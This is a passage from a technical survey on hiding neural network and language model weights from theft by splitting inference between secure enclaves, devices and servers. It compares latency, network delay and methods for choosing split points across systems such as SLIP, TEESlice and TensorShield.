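For the largest model, using the secure environment in every layer made inference 3.6 times slower, while using it only at the beginning and end added 9%. LLaMA2-70b has 2.5 times as many layers as LLaMA2-7b, but crossing in every layer added 14 times as much time, so fixed delays explain only part of the difference between models. Larger activations and more computation in the secure environment probably account for much of the rest.

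Shuffling hides the weights less well than a fresh random mask. If a company has fine-tuned a public model, as Yuan and colleagues did for their own services, an attacker might recover the original order by comparing the shuffled weights with the public ones. *Amulet* uses stronger obfuscation but must renew it for each inference, which for a language model means every token. TZ-LLM needs no obfuscation because it keeps the whole model in the secure world.

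STIP has also run outside the laboratory, in a chatbot based on a model with 70 billion weights. Over three months it processed more than 100 million tokens, taking an average of about 105 milliseconds per token, 12% longer than the unprotected service. Users' devices and the server exchange data for every token, so a slow network connection can add much more delay than the secure environment does.

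## Network delay when part of the model stays on a server

A company can also keep the shielded part of its model on its own server and ship only the remaining layers to customers. The secret weights never reach the device, so breaking the device's hardware protection does not reveal them. But every exchange between the two parts crosses a network. A round trip of 40 milliseconds takes about 8,000 times as long as a call into a patched SGX enclave.

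The delay for one exchange is

> delay = round-trip time + (bytes up ÷ upload rate) + (bytes down ÷ download rate) + server queueing and compute

*DSSD* (2025), which splits a language model's work between a device and a server, treats round-trip time as a constant because it does not depend on message size. A design that sends a few large messages therefore needs high bandwidth, while one that sends many small messages needs a short round trip.

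An image classifier split at one point sends a single message to the server. At 10 megabits per second, uploading VGG16's activation takes about 10 seconds if the split comes after the first convolution (12.8 MB) and about 0.08 seconds if it comes after the last pooling layer (0.1 MB).

The activations a split language model sends are small, but it must send them for every token it generates. With a 40-millisecond round trip and one exchange per token, it can produce at most 25 tokens a second, however fast the two machines are. If the model has 32 layers and each needs its own exchange, a token takes at least 1.28 seconds, and a 200-token answer takes more than four minutes.

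### Neurosurgeon's measured cuts

Measured cuts between a device and a server go back to *Neurosurgeon* (Kang, Hauswald and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to save time and battery power, not to keep the model secret. Kang and colleagues ran layers of many sizes on both machines and fitted a formula to the results for each type of layer. For a fully connected layer, for example, the formula predicts the running time from the number of inputs and outputs. When an app needs a result, the system chooses a cut in three steps:

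1. It reads the type and size of each layer and predicts how long the layer would take on the device and on the server.
2. It divides the size of each activation by the current upload rate to predict the transfer time.
3. It adds up the total time for every possible cut, including running everything on one side, and picks the fastest. It can also pick the option that uses the least energy on the device.

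The tests ran eight neural networks for images, speech and text on a Jetson TK1 mobile development board and a server with a Tesla K40 GPU, connected by Wi-Fi, LTE or 3G. Uploading a 152 KB photo took 95 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and 870 over 3G, while the server's GPU ran AlexNet in 6 milliseconds. With Wi-Fi and the board's own GPU, splitting AlexNet after the last pooling layer gave the lowest latency, half that of running the whole network on the server. The activation at that point is about a quarter the size of the photo.

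Across all the tests, *Neurosurgeon* was on average 3.1 times faster than the server-only version, and at best 40.7 times faster. It reduced the device's energy use by 59.5% on average.

These gains do not apply to a split that hides weights. *Neurosurgeon* split the network between the device and the server in only one of 48 combinations of network, connection and processor, and ran it entirely on one side in the other 47. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from running the whole network on the device when that was faster, which a company with secret weights cannot allow. Both machines also held the complete model so that the split point could move when the connection changed.

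In the same tests, MAUI, an older system for moving work to a server, cut a VGG network at a bad point, just before its second convolution, and sent the 12.8 MB activation over LTE. Inference took 20.5 times as long as running the whole network on the server.

### SLIP and its latency estimate

SLIP, a design by Refael and colleagues, aims to prevent model theft. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices in order of importance. For each matrix it splits, the server keeps roughly the 50 most important components, and the device receives the sum of the rest. Removing fewer than ten components from one type of layer in a single block could raise a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 10 to several thousand.

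Each split matrix requires one exchange. The device multiplies the input, masked as in Slalom, by its part of the matrix. The server multiplies the unmasked input by its own, much smaller part. It then unmasks the device's product, adds the two products and applies the non-linear function.

Refael and colleagues calculated the latency of this scheme but did not measure it. In their example, based on Llama 2, 70 of the 224 weight matrices are split. They assume a network delay of 35 milliseconds in each direction and a bandwidth of 25 MB per second. They calculate 150.34 milliseconds for computing on the device, 71.31 milliseconds for data transfer and 0.66 milliseconds for computing on the server.

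The transfer time covers only one exchange. An activation of 4,096 four-byte values takes up 16,384 bytes, and sending one each way takes

> 2 × 35 ms + 2 × 16,384 bytes ÷ 25 MB per second = 71.31 ms

The 70 exchanges would take about 5 seconds per token. Grouping the matrices that share an input would reduce the exchanges to 40, which would still take almost 3 seconds. If 35 milliseconds is in fact the time for a full round trip, both totals would fall by about half.

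The estimate also combines computing time for 32 tokens with transfer time for one. Sending the activations of all 32 tokens through the 70 exchanges would take about 7.8 seconds.

A chatbot that reaches its server over the internet cannot realistically achieve the "minimal impact on latency" that Refael and colleagues promise in their abstract. They recommend splitting very few layers when users need answers in real time, and consider the method better suited to offline jobs such as summarising and indexing. They also suggest using a TEE as the trusted side, which would avoid the network if the TEE were in the same machine.

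Their figure of 1.5% for the server's share of the computation is probably also too low, because it appears to assume that the server mixes 50 prepared masks. With completely new masks, the server would have to compute new unmasking values for every token, as Slalom's enclave does. Doing this for 70 of the 224 matrices takes about 31% of the whole model's arithmetic.

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves that the protocol hides the server's weights when the masks are uniformly random, provided that the part of the model on the device does not usefully help a thief. It also adds a check on the device's results, similar to Slalom's. It refers to the earlier paper for evidence on latency, so SLIP's speed over a real network remains unmeasured.

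### A split measured over the internet

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) measures a split that protects the user's text from the server. The user's computer, with an RTX 3090 GPU, runs the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 layers and converts between text and numbers. A rented A100 GPU runs the 28 layers in between. The same layout could hide those 28 layers from the user, although the server would do most of the work.

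The two machines make one exchange per token and send about 8 KB each way.

| Part of the time for one token | Milliseconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network round trip | 77.4 | 64% |
| User's GPU | 26.2 | 22% |
| Server's GPU | 15.9 | 13% |
| Packing and unpacking data | 1.0 | 1% |

The split system took about 120 milliseconds per token, or 8.3 tokens a second, compared with about 39 tokens a second when the user's GPU ran the whole model alone. A larger model with 12 billion weights was almost as fast when split, at 8.0 tokens a second, because the network delay stayed the same.

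The connection software also affects speed. An early version that sent each activation as text in a separate web request ran at 1.4 tokens a second. Keeping one connection open and sending raw binary data, along with other changes, raised this to 7.8.

Other recent designs also leave much of the model on the server. In *What Does the Server See?* (2026), the device holds the first blocks of a proprietary model and the server holds the rest, so the two communicate for every token. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) puts only the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, in an SGX enclave on the user's machine. Remote servers run all the other layers, partly to protect the model's parameters. These designs hide more weights than SLIP does but save the owner less computing.

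### Smaller messages

Compressing activations saves much more time when processing a long prompt than when generating output. At 10 megabits per second, the 8 KB activation for one token uploads in 6.6 milliseconds. Compressing it to a quarter of its size saves about 5 milliseconds, which is small compared with a 40-millisecond round trip. The activations for a 6,000-token prompt total 49 MB and take 39 seconds to upload, so the same compression saves 29 seconds.

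Compression also takes time. *Range Asymmetric Numeral Systems-Based Lightweight Intermediate Feature Compression for Split Computing* (2025) counts encoding on the device, transmission, decoding on the server and loading the result into the GPU as part of the delay. On a fast connection, encoding and decoding can take more time than they save in transmission.

Many compression methods discard some detail, but *Memory- and Latency-Constrained Inference of Large Language Models via Adaptive Split Computing* (2025) reports negligible loss of accuracy from its two-stage method. Masked activations are harder to compress because a uniformly random mask removes the patterns that compression relies on. A design like SLIP would therefore have to round activations before masking them.

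Placing the shielded part in the last layers greatly reduces the upload for an image network, but not for a Transformer, whose activations are usually the same size after every layer. It does reduce the Transformer's download, because the server can return a token instead of an activation. For the 6,000-token prompt, this avoids sending 49 MB back to the device.

However, the last layers may be less worth protecting. Refael and colleagues found that skipping early blocks of three language models damaged performance more than skipping the last ones.

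### Several tokens per exchange

Speculative decoding reduces the number of exchanges. A small draft model on the device guesses the next few tokens, and the large model on the server checks them all in one pass. The server accepts the guesses up to the first wrong one and then adds a token of its own.

Lyu, Irukulapati and Champati (2026), in *Speculation at a Distance*, calculate the speed as

> time per token = (drafting + round trip + transmission + checking) ÷ average tokens per round

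If the server has a 70% chance of accepting each guess, a round of five guesses yields 2.9 tokens on average. With a 40-millisecond round trip, the network then limits the model to about 73 tokens a second instead of 25, not counting the time for drafting and checking.

In this arrangement, the server holds the entire large model and could write the answer alone. The table shows the longest round trip, in milliseconds, at which drafting on the device is still faster than letting the server do so, assuming the device makes five guesses per round at 10 milliseconds each.

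| Server's time per token | 50% accepted | 70% accepted | 85% accepted | 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 47 | 144 | 265 | 319 |
| 50 ms | Never faster | 47 | 108 | 134 |
| 30 ms | Never faster | 8 | 45 | 61 |
| 20 ms | Never faster | Never faster | 13 | 24 |

Lyu and colleagues cite measured round trips of about 25 milliseconds on 4G and 37 to 150 milliseconds on 5G, so drafting on the device rarely helps when the server is fast. If the server can hold both models, drafting there is faster because the guesses don't have to cross the network. They conclude that drafting on devices mainly helps by letting a busy server handle more users.

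Large messages can also cancel the gain. *Distributed LLM Inference via Communication-Efficient Speculative Decoding* (2026) compares two ways of sending four guessed tokens from a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Sending the probability of every possible token takes 402.2 kB per round, or about 0.3 seconds at 10 megabits per second. The paper's method sends 24 bytes per round.

Guessing ahead also works when the large model itself is split. Cunningham's system collects likely word sequences during its own computation, so it needs no draft model. It gained only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per exchange on average, and its best setting raised the speed from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens a second. Code, which is repetitive, reached 10.5 tokens a second. Creative writing became slightly slower because each exchange carried more data and required more computing.

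In SLIP, using a draft model to guess five tokens at a time, with a 70% acceptance rate, would reduce network time from 5 seconds per token to about 1.7 seconds. A draft model that predicts the secret model's output this well might itself be worth stealing.

### Nearby servers

A server closer to the user shortens every exchange. Cunningham projects that a 20-millisecond round trip would raise the measured system's speed to 15.9 tokens a second. With no network delay, the speed would reach only about 23 tokens a second, because the other work takes 42.9 milliseconds per token. SLIP's 70 exchanges would still take 0.44 seconds per token with a 5-millisecond round trip.

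Physical distance does not reliably indicate the delay. One provider that Cunningham tested routed all traffic for its Texas servers through Virginia, which lengthened the round trip to 200–400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens a second.

Using nearby servers also means the company has to store its secret weights at more sites and secure each one. A server in a customer's own building may need a TEE.

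### Keeping the server available

The device cannot finish an inference without the server, so the server needs enough capacity for everyone using the model at once. When Kang and colleagues ran AlexNet wholly on a server, latency rose from 105 to 753 milliseconds as the server approached its peak load. *Neurosurgeon* kept latency below 380 milliseconds by moving work to the device, but a split that hides weights must keep the hidden part on the server. With a language model, users wait in the queue again for every token, so a 10-millisecond queue adds 2 seconds to a 200-token answer.

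The server also has to store the key-value cache for its own layers in each conversation. If activations have 4,096 two-byte values and attention heads don't share keys and values, two shielded layers need about 0.33 GB for a 10,000-token conversation, or 330 GB for a thousand such conversations.

The model also stops working when the device is offline. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) names rural areas and disaster zones as places where dependence on a remote server is a particular problem. Elsewhere, network delay still varies from moment to moment, so a design that needs many exchanges per answer is more likely to have a slow one.

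*SpecRelay* (2026) chooses between the device and the cloud for each query and answers on the device when the round trip is long. A company with secret weights could do this only if it had a second, less valuable model that it was willing to ship in full.

### Compared with serving the whole model remotely

A company can avoid most of this delay by keeping the entire model on the server. The device sends the prompt once, and the server streams back tokens as it generates them, without waiting for a reply to each one. The table shows the total round-trip delay for a 200-token answer if each round trip takes 40 milliseconds, excluding time for data transfer and computing.

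| Design | Exchanges | Time spent on round trips |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model on the server | 1 | 0.04 s |
| Device drafts five tokens at a time, 70% accepted | 68 | 2.7 s |
| One exchange per token | 200 | 8 s |
| One exchange per layer, 32 layers | 6,400 | 256 s |
| SLIP with 70 split matrices | 14,000 | 560 s |

For language models, remote serving also sends less data than split inference does. A 6,000-token prompt is about 24 KB of text, which uploads in 0.02 seconds at 10 megabits per second, but its activations take 39 seconds. The difference is small for image classifiers, because a compressed photo is often about the same size as a late activation.

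Keeping the whole model on the server protects all the weights from direct copying, not only the shielded ones. Splitting the model mainly saves the company computing power, which is the reason Refael and colleagues give for using customers' devices. But if SLIP used new masks every time, its server would still do about a third of the model's arithmetic.

That saving is easiest to justify when nobody is waiting for the result. A device that indexes documents overnight can process some while data for others is in transit, which hides most of the round-trip delay. Bandwidth still limits the speed. SLIP's example sends about 2.3 MB per token in total, so a 25 MB/s connection can handle only about 11 tokens per second.

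## Choosing where to split the model

Once a designer knows how long each layer, copy and switch takes, choosing a split becomes an optimisation problem. A company that has decided how much of its model to protect looks for the fastest way to do so:

> minimise total time, subject to secure memory used ≤ limit and amount shielded ≥ requirement

A company whose app must respond within a fixed time instead protects as much as that time allows:

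> maximise amount shielded, subject to secure memory used ≤ limit and total time ≤ budget

Without the security requirement, the fastest split in the first version would be to shield no layers, because layers nearly always run faster in the normal world.

### A five-layer example

Suppose a network has five layers, and each takes ten times as long inside the secure world as outside it.

| Layer | Time outside | Time inside | Weights | Output |
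|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 100 ms | 1 MB | 12 MB |
| 2 | 8 ms | 80 ms | 4 MB | 3 MB |
| 3 | 8 ms | 80 ms | 10 MB | 0.8 MB |
| 4 | 6 ms | 60 ms | 60 MB | 0.1 MB |
| 5 | 1 ms | 10 ms | 4 MB | negligible |

Copying data between worlds takes 1 ms per MB, and each switch between them takes 0.1 ms. The secure world has room for 16 MB of weights, and the network's input is small enough to ignore.

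Unprotected, the network takes 33 ms. Shielding only layer 5 requires two switches and one copy of 0.1 MB:

> 32 ms outside + 10 ms inside + 0.1 ms copying + 0.2 ms switching = 42.3 ms

This protects 4 MB of the 79 MB of weights, or 5%. Shielding layers 3 and 5 protects 18% but takes almost three times as long:

> 24 ms outside + 90 ms inside + 3.9 ms copying + 0.4 ms switching = 118.3 ms

This adds 85.3 ms to the unprotected time, of which 81 ms comes from slower computation. Layers 4 and 5 together hold 81% of the weights, but they don't fit in secure memory.

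Five layers allow 32 combinations, of which 14 fit, including the one that shields no layers. Only five of the 14 are worth considering, because for each of the other nine, some alternative is faster and protects at least as many weights.

| Layers shielded | Time | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 ms | 0% |
| 5 | 42.3 ms | 5% |
| 3 | 109.0 ms | 13% |
| 3 and 5 | 118.3 ms | 18% |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 220.5 ms | 19% |

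With a budget of 100 ms, the company can shield only layer 5. With 120 ms, it can shield layers 3 and 5. Adding layer 1 would take another 102 ms and protect only 1 MB more.

The example counts only weights against the memory limit. Layer 3 also needs 3 MB for its input, which would bring the total to 17 MB if layer 5's weights were already loaded. A real program would have to load those weights after layer 3 finished, which would take extra time.

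### Searching for the best split

In a chain, each layer passes its output only to the next one. If the secure world runs the last layers, a chain of L layers has L + 1 possible cuts, so a program can calculate the time for each and pick the best. In the example, this search selects only layer 5 for the secure world, because any longer run of final layers includes layer 4.

Oztas, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *DPU or GPU for Accelerating Neural Networks Inference*, split several image networks between a neural accelerator near the camera, which ran the first layers, and a GPU, which ran the rest. They did not consider security. They tried every cut, from 16 for ResNet18 to 57 for ResNet152, but call exhaustive search infeasible because each cut needs its own test run. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast AI Model Partition for Split Learning over Edge Networks*, consider it simple and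 efficient for networks whose layers form a chain. A company with one model and one device can easily manage 57 test runs, so the effort becomes a problem only with many models and devices.

The best cut also depends on whether the goal is low latency or high throughput. Oztas and colleagues processed a stream of images with both processors working at once, so the slower half of the model limited throughput. Their best cuts were usually near the point where both halves took equally long. For a single image, latency depends on the sum of the two halves' times.

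A design that can shield several separate groups of layers has far more choices, over a million for a 20-layer network. Dynamic programming avoids trying them all. It works through the layers in order and, for each combination of world and secure memory used so far, keeps only the fastest way of getting there:

> best time after layer i = time for layer i + the smaller of (best time after layer i − 1 in the same world) and (best time after layer i − 1 in the other world + copy + switch)

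The method keeps only the fastest route to each state because the remaining time depends only on where the last activation is and how much memory is left. In the example, the fastest way to finish layer 3 in the secure world with 10 MB of weights loaded takes 101.1 ms. Switching to the normal world to run layer 4 brings the total to 108.0 ms, returning to the secure world to run layer 5 brings it to 118.2 ms, and the final switch brings it to 118.3 ms. For 50 layers and a 16 MB limit counted in whole megabytes, the program fills in a table of 1,700 entries instead of trying about 10¹⁵ combinations.

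The same table shows the fastest way to shield any number of megabytes of weights, because the shielded weights are the ones in secure memory. A designer who measures protection by something other than megabytes has to track that measure separately.

#### Networks with branches

Many networks have branches. In ResNet, for example, some connections carry an activation past several layers and add it back later. One approach is to consider only the points where a single cut separates all earlier layers from all later ones. *Partitioning and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Edge Clusters* (2023) found at least 25 such points in almost all the models it examined. This makes the search easy but rules out cuts inside a branching block, some of which might be better.

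A minimum cut considers those cuts too. According to *Inference Time Optimization Using BranchyNet Partitioning* (2020), a system called DADS used this method to handle branching networks, which Neurosurgeon could not. Li and colleagues describe a version for training a model across a device and a server. For inference in two worlds, it would work like this:

1. Draw a point for each layer, one for the normal world and one for the secure world.
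2. Connect each layer to the secure-world point with a line whose weight is the layer's running time in the normal world. Connect it to the normal-world point with a line whose weight is its running time in the secure world.
3. Connect each layer to the layers that use its output, with the time for copying and switching as the weight.
4. Find the set of lines with the lowest total weight that, when removed, separates the two worlds.

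Each layer runs in the world whose point it is still connected to. In step 2, a layer's line to each world has a weight equal to its running time in the other world, because removing the line to the secure world keeps the layer in the normal world and adds its normal-world running time to the total.

Standard algorithms solve this problem quickly. Li and colleagues found the best partition within milliseconds, and treating each repeated block of layers as one point made the search up to 13 times faster.

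When two layers in the other world use the same output, it has to cross only once, but the graph counts it twice. *Adaptive DNN Surgery for Selfish Inference Acceleration with On-demand Edge Resource* (2023) solves this by adding a node after the layer that produces the output, so that the cut passes through one edge instead of several. It also proves that the minimum cut is always a valid way to divide the network.

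A designer can force a chosen layer into the secure world by giving it an infinite running time in the normal world. But an ordinary minimum cut cannot enforce a limit of 16 MB or require that the split shield 18% of the weights, because those conditions depend on all the layers together. Integer programming can enforce them by representing each possible placement of each layer as a 0 or a 1, adding the limits as constraints, and using a general-purpose solver to search the combinations. The search can take a very long time in the worst case, but a company has to run it only once for each model and type of device.

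### Measuring layer times

All these methods need the running time of every layer in both worlds. The most direct way to measure it is to run each layer repeatedly on the target device. *AegisDNN* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) chooses which layers to run in an SGX enclave for inference that must finish by a deadline, so it uses the longest time observed for each layer, not the average.

*TensorShield* also measures the time taken to transfer data, mask it and remove the disguise from weights. Taking these measurements for all the models tested took 23 minutes on a HiKey960 board. The paper gives 1 hour 25 minutes for a Raspberry Pi 3B+, although the listed parts add up to 2 hours 23 minutes. The measurements are quick enough to do once for each type of device, but an app that runs on hundreds of phone models would need far more testing.

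Prediction can replace some measurements. Neurosurgeon fitted a formula to each type of layer. Oztas and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,700 randomly generated image networks, and it predicted the best cut with 96.27% accuracy. Simpler methods did badly because they ignored the order of the layers. The training data came from one pair of processors, so a different pair would probably need new measurements.

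The secure world slows some layers much more than others, so multiplying all the times by a constant does not adapt them to another device. Xiang and colleagues used a desktop with a Core i7-7700K processor and an RTX 2080 Super GPU. One fully connected layer of AlexNet took over 50 times as long in the enclave as on the GPU. The layer needed more than 200 MB, so the 128 MB enclave had to use paging. Three small layers of PilotNet, a network that steers a car, ran faster in the enclave because preparing the GPU and copying data to it took longer than the computation. A server with a larger enclave would avoid the paging, and its best split could be quite different.

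The best place to split a model can also depend on how data reaches the GPU. When Oztas and colleagues sent data through the computer's main memory instead of directly, the best split in VGG16 moved from position 12 to position 17.

Running times vary even more when other programs use the enclave. Xiang and colleagues ran a test program that repeatedly read 30 MB inside an enclave. When a second program started reading 200 MB there, the first took 3.7 times as long on average and 120 times as long at worst. Their system therefore lets only one task use the enclave at a time.

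### Choosing layers under a deadline

AegisDNN protects against attackers who change bits in memory to make a network give wrong answers, not against model theft. The layers it chooses may not be the right ones for keeping a model secret, but its search method could be used for either purpose.

Xiang and colleagues first corrupted each layer in turn and recorded how often the network's answer changed. In AlexNet, corrupting the weights of layer 19 changed the answer 39% of the time, and protecting that layer took 262 ms. Corrupting layer 17 changed the answer only 9% of the time, but protecting it took 1,184 ms.

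The combined effect of protecting several layers differs from the sum of their individual effects, because running two neighbouring layers in the enclave also protects the activation that passes between them and avoids copying it. Testing every combination of AlexNet's 22 layers would have taken an estimated 33 years, so Xiang and colleagues tested 1,024 random combinations over 72 hours and fitted a formula that estimates the rest, with an average error of about 1.2 percentage points.

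The dynamic programme starts with a single protected run of layers. For each stretch of the network, it compares three choices: protect the whole stretch, leave its first layer on the GPU, or leave its last layer there. It then combines separate runs, up to a maximum that the user sets (five in the tests). This maximum also limits the number of switches and copies.

For two networks sharing a computer, the search took 80 ms, while an exhaustive search took 508 seconds. The exhaustive search's choice missed 0.01% fewer deadlines, and the other results were almost identical.

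A larger test imitated a self-driving car by running seven tasks, including reading signs and steering, with deadlines from 30 to 300 ms. The table shows the results under the higher of two attack rates.

| Choice of layers | Deadlines missed | Answers unchanged by a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the GPU | 0% | 57.9% |
| AegisDNN | 1.5% | 93.1% |
| Most vulnerable layers, ignoring time | about 97% | 73.9% |
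| Everything in the enclave | about 97% | 100% |

Protecting only the most vulnerable layers, without considering time, caused almost as many missed deadlines as protecting every layer. It also gave less protection than AegisDNN because it did not account for how layers work together.

### TEESlice and the smallest shielded share

Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a model that must be in the secure world to make theft almost as hard as with full shielding. They measured its size as a share of the model's arithmetic. For each existing method, they shielded more and more of the model and attacked each version. The attacker had a public model of the same type and could query the protected model a limited number of times.

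In tests of four methods on three networks and four image datasets, 35 of the 48 combinations required shielding all of the model's computation.

| What the method shields | Average share needed against theft | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82% | 37–100% |
| First layers | 95% | 39–100% |
| Largest weights | 91% | 61–100% |
| Random layers | 95% | 61–100% |
| TEESlice's private pieces | 5% | 0.3–12% |

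The share of the arithmetic that had to be shielded also varied unpredictably. For AlexNet, shielding the last 39% was enough with the STL-10 photographs, but CIFAR-10 required 100%. A company therefore cannot reuse one model's safe split for another. The tests moved the split in coarse steps, such as whole blocks of layers, so the true minimum could be somewhat lower than the table shows.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the order of work. A company normally trains the whole model on its private data and then looks for a part to shield, by which time private information has spread through all the weights. TEESlice divides the model first:

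1. It takes a public network and leaves its weights unchanged.
2. It adds small private pieces that connect nearby layers, each about 18 times smaller than the layer it supplements.
3. It trains the pieces on the private data, along with a number for each piece that shows how much it contributes.
4. It removes the pieces that contribute least, trains the rest again and repeats.
5. It keeps the smallest version whose accuracy is above 99% of the original model's.

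Every weight trained on private data is in one of the pieces, and all the pieces run in the secure world, so the search only has to check each version's accuracy, without attacking it. Training takes about as long as it does for the original model. Accuracy mostly rose for AlexNet and fell by an average of 0.34% for the other models.

The paper claims a more than tenfold saving in secure-world arithmetic, not in time. TEESlice needed 17 to 19 times less of this arithmetic than the other methods to protect against model theft. The saving is smaller if the company only wants to stop attackers from learning whose records were in the training data. For that purpose, shielding the last layers required 17% of the model's arithmetic on average, about three times TEESlice's share.

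In measured running time, TEESlice was on average 18 times faster than a fully shielded model, but VGG16 raises this average considerably. The speedup was 27 to 47 times for VGG16 and only 6 to 13 times for AlexNet and ResNet18. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet18 as the public network in every case, so the TEESlice versions ran at similar speeds, from 41 to 86 images per second. VGG16 gained most because its fully shielded version was so slow.

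The speeds also appear to leave out the time spent preparing masks. TEESlice, like Slalom, needs new masks for every inference, so if the company prepares them on its own computers, it has to keep sending more to the device.

### TensorShield's choice of place

*TensorShield* takes an already trained model and selects individual tensors to protect, such as the weights in one convolution, instead of whole layers. A tensor ranks highly if its weights contribute a lot to the model's performance and if it makes the network focus on different parts of an image than the public version does. The system then simulates an attacker stealing a copy of the model, and protects tensors from the top of the ranking until that copy is at most one percentage point more accurate than with full shielding. It judges each trial on at most the first 20 rounds of training, instead of the usual 100.

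The next step is to decide where to process each protected tensor. It can stay on the CPU in the secure world, or be masked and sent to the normal world's CPU or GPU, which adds time for masking and unmasking. *TensorShield* formulates this choice as an integer programme that minimises computing and switching time.

The paper calls the problem too hard to solve exactly and simplifies it by ignoring switching time, so that the fastest option can be chosen for each tensor independently. This has little effect on the results, since communication took at most about 6% of the total time in the published breakdown. But the simplification may not have been necessary, because switching time in the formula as written depends only on neighbouring tensors, and dynamic programming could find the exact answer quickly.

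The memory limit is a bigger weakness because the formula checks only that each tensor fits in secure memory by itself, not that all of them fit together. In the five-layer example, layers 2, 3 and 5 would each fit within a 16 MB limit, but together they need 18 MB. The method works only if the program loads the tensors one at a time or the protected part is small.

Choosing the place by speed makes a clear difference. On the HiKey960 board, ResNet18 took the following times per image:

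| Image size | Fully shielded, Occlumency's method | GroupCover | TensorShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.30 s | 0.93 s | 0.12 s |
| 128 × 128 | 1.37 s | 1.08 s | 0.63 s |
| 224 × 224 | 3.82 s | Out of memory | 0.86 s |

TensorShield kept the protected tensors in the secure world for the smallest images and used the GPU for the larger ones, so the best placement changed with image size even with the same network and board.

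Across all tests on this board, TensorShield was on average 5.9 times faster than GroupCover and 4.3 times faster than full shielding. On the Raspberry Pi, where it ran without a GPU, the speedups fell to 1.7 and 2.1 times. TensorShield used 7% more energy than an unprotected model on the HiKey960's GPU and 61% more than one on the Raspberry Pi's CPU.

### Measures of the amount shielded

An optimiser can maximise "the amount shielded" only if the designer defines it. Papers quantify it by counting layers, bytes of weights or arithmetic operations, or by attacking the model and measuring how much accuracy the stolen copy loses. The first three measures give different results in the five-layer example, assuming that arithmetic is proportional to running time outside the secure world.

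| Layers shielded | Number of layers | Share of weights | Share of arithmetic | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 6% | 55% | 198.2 ms |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 18% | 27% | 118.3 ms |
| 3 | 1 | 13% | 24% | 109.0 ms |

The first two choices have the same number of layers. Of all the choices, layers 1 and 2 have the fewest weights, fewer even than layer 3 alone, but require the most arithmetic.

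Real networks show even larger differences. VGG16's first fully connected layer has about 2,800 times as many weights as its second convolution but needs only an eighteenth as many multiplications. A designer would therefore shield the fully connected layer if choosing by bytes and the convolution if choosing by multiplications.

The number of bytes shielded helps check the memory limit, and the amount of arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the added time. Zhang and colleagues used arithmetic because they could not measure every model on every kind of secure hardware. They confirmed that running time in SGX rose with the shielded share of arithmetic. However, within one method, each larger setting shields everything the smaller ones do, so time would rise with almost any measure. The result therefore does not show that different sets of layers with equal arithmetic take equal time, and AlexNet's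 paging layer suggests that their times can differ greatly.

None of the three measures reliably shows how well a split prevents theft. When *TensorShield* protected a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, shielding about 8% of the weights made the stolen copy nearly as poor as full shielding did. Shielding the last four layers failed to prevent theft, even though it covered over 85% of the weights and would rank about ten times better by bytes protected.

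Measuring the stolen copy comes closest to what the company cares about, but the result depends on the attack. *TensorShield* used the same kind of attack to choose tensors and to test the result, so a different attack might do better against it. The measure also takes much longer, because each candidate split requires training a copy. Since the effects of shielding separate layers are not additive, dynamic programming can no longer guarantee the best split.

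### When the cheapest cut protects too little

An optimiser that minimises time will favour small layers near the end of the network. In the example, shielding layer 5 adds only 9.3 ms, and *DarkneTZ* added about 3% to CPU time by shielding the final step. But such cuts can leave almost everything of value outside the secure world. When Zhang and colleagues shielded the last classification layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the stolen copy was 87.6% accurate, compared with 95.9% with no shielding and 19.9% with full shielding. Shielding that layer achieved about 11% of the reduction in accuracy that full shielding did.

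A stricter security requirement corrects the formula, but the optimiser can save very little time if nearly the whole model has to be in the secure world, as Zhang and colleagues usually found. *TensorShield*'s result suggests that choosing tensors more selectively can sometimes avoid this, since the earlier tests moved whole layers, random layers or the largest weights. On microcontrollers, though, *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* warns that fine-grained splits stall the processor at every crossing between worlds.

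Other designers change the model instead of searching for a better place to split it. TEESlice concentrates the private information in a small part of the model. It suits a company that can retrain its model from a public one, but not a company that has to protect a finished model as it is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, extend the method to language models by training small LoRA adapters as the private part, and again report about ten times less computation.

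*Amulet* disguises the whole model, so there is no cut to choose, but inference takes several times as long as with the unprotected model. Zheng and colleagues still split the model but rewrite the convolutions to reduce computation in the secure world.

*TEE-X* (2026), designed for large vision models, reduces the computation in each layer to suit the secure world's speed. It groups layers by sensitivity and divides a fixed computing budget among the groups in proportion to their total sensitivity, so layers that matter more for accuracy keep more of their computation. This makes the work fit the time available, but it does not by itself identify which weights would be useful to a thief.
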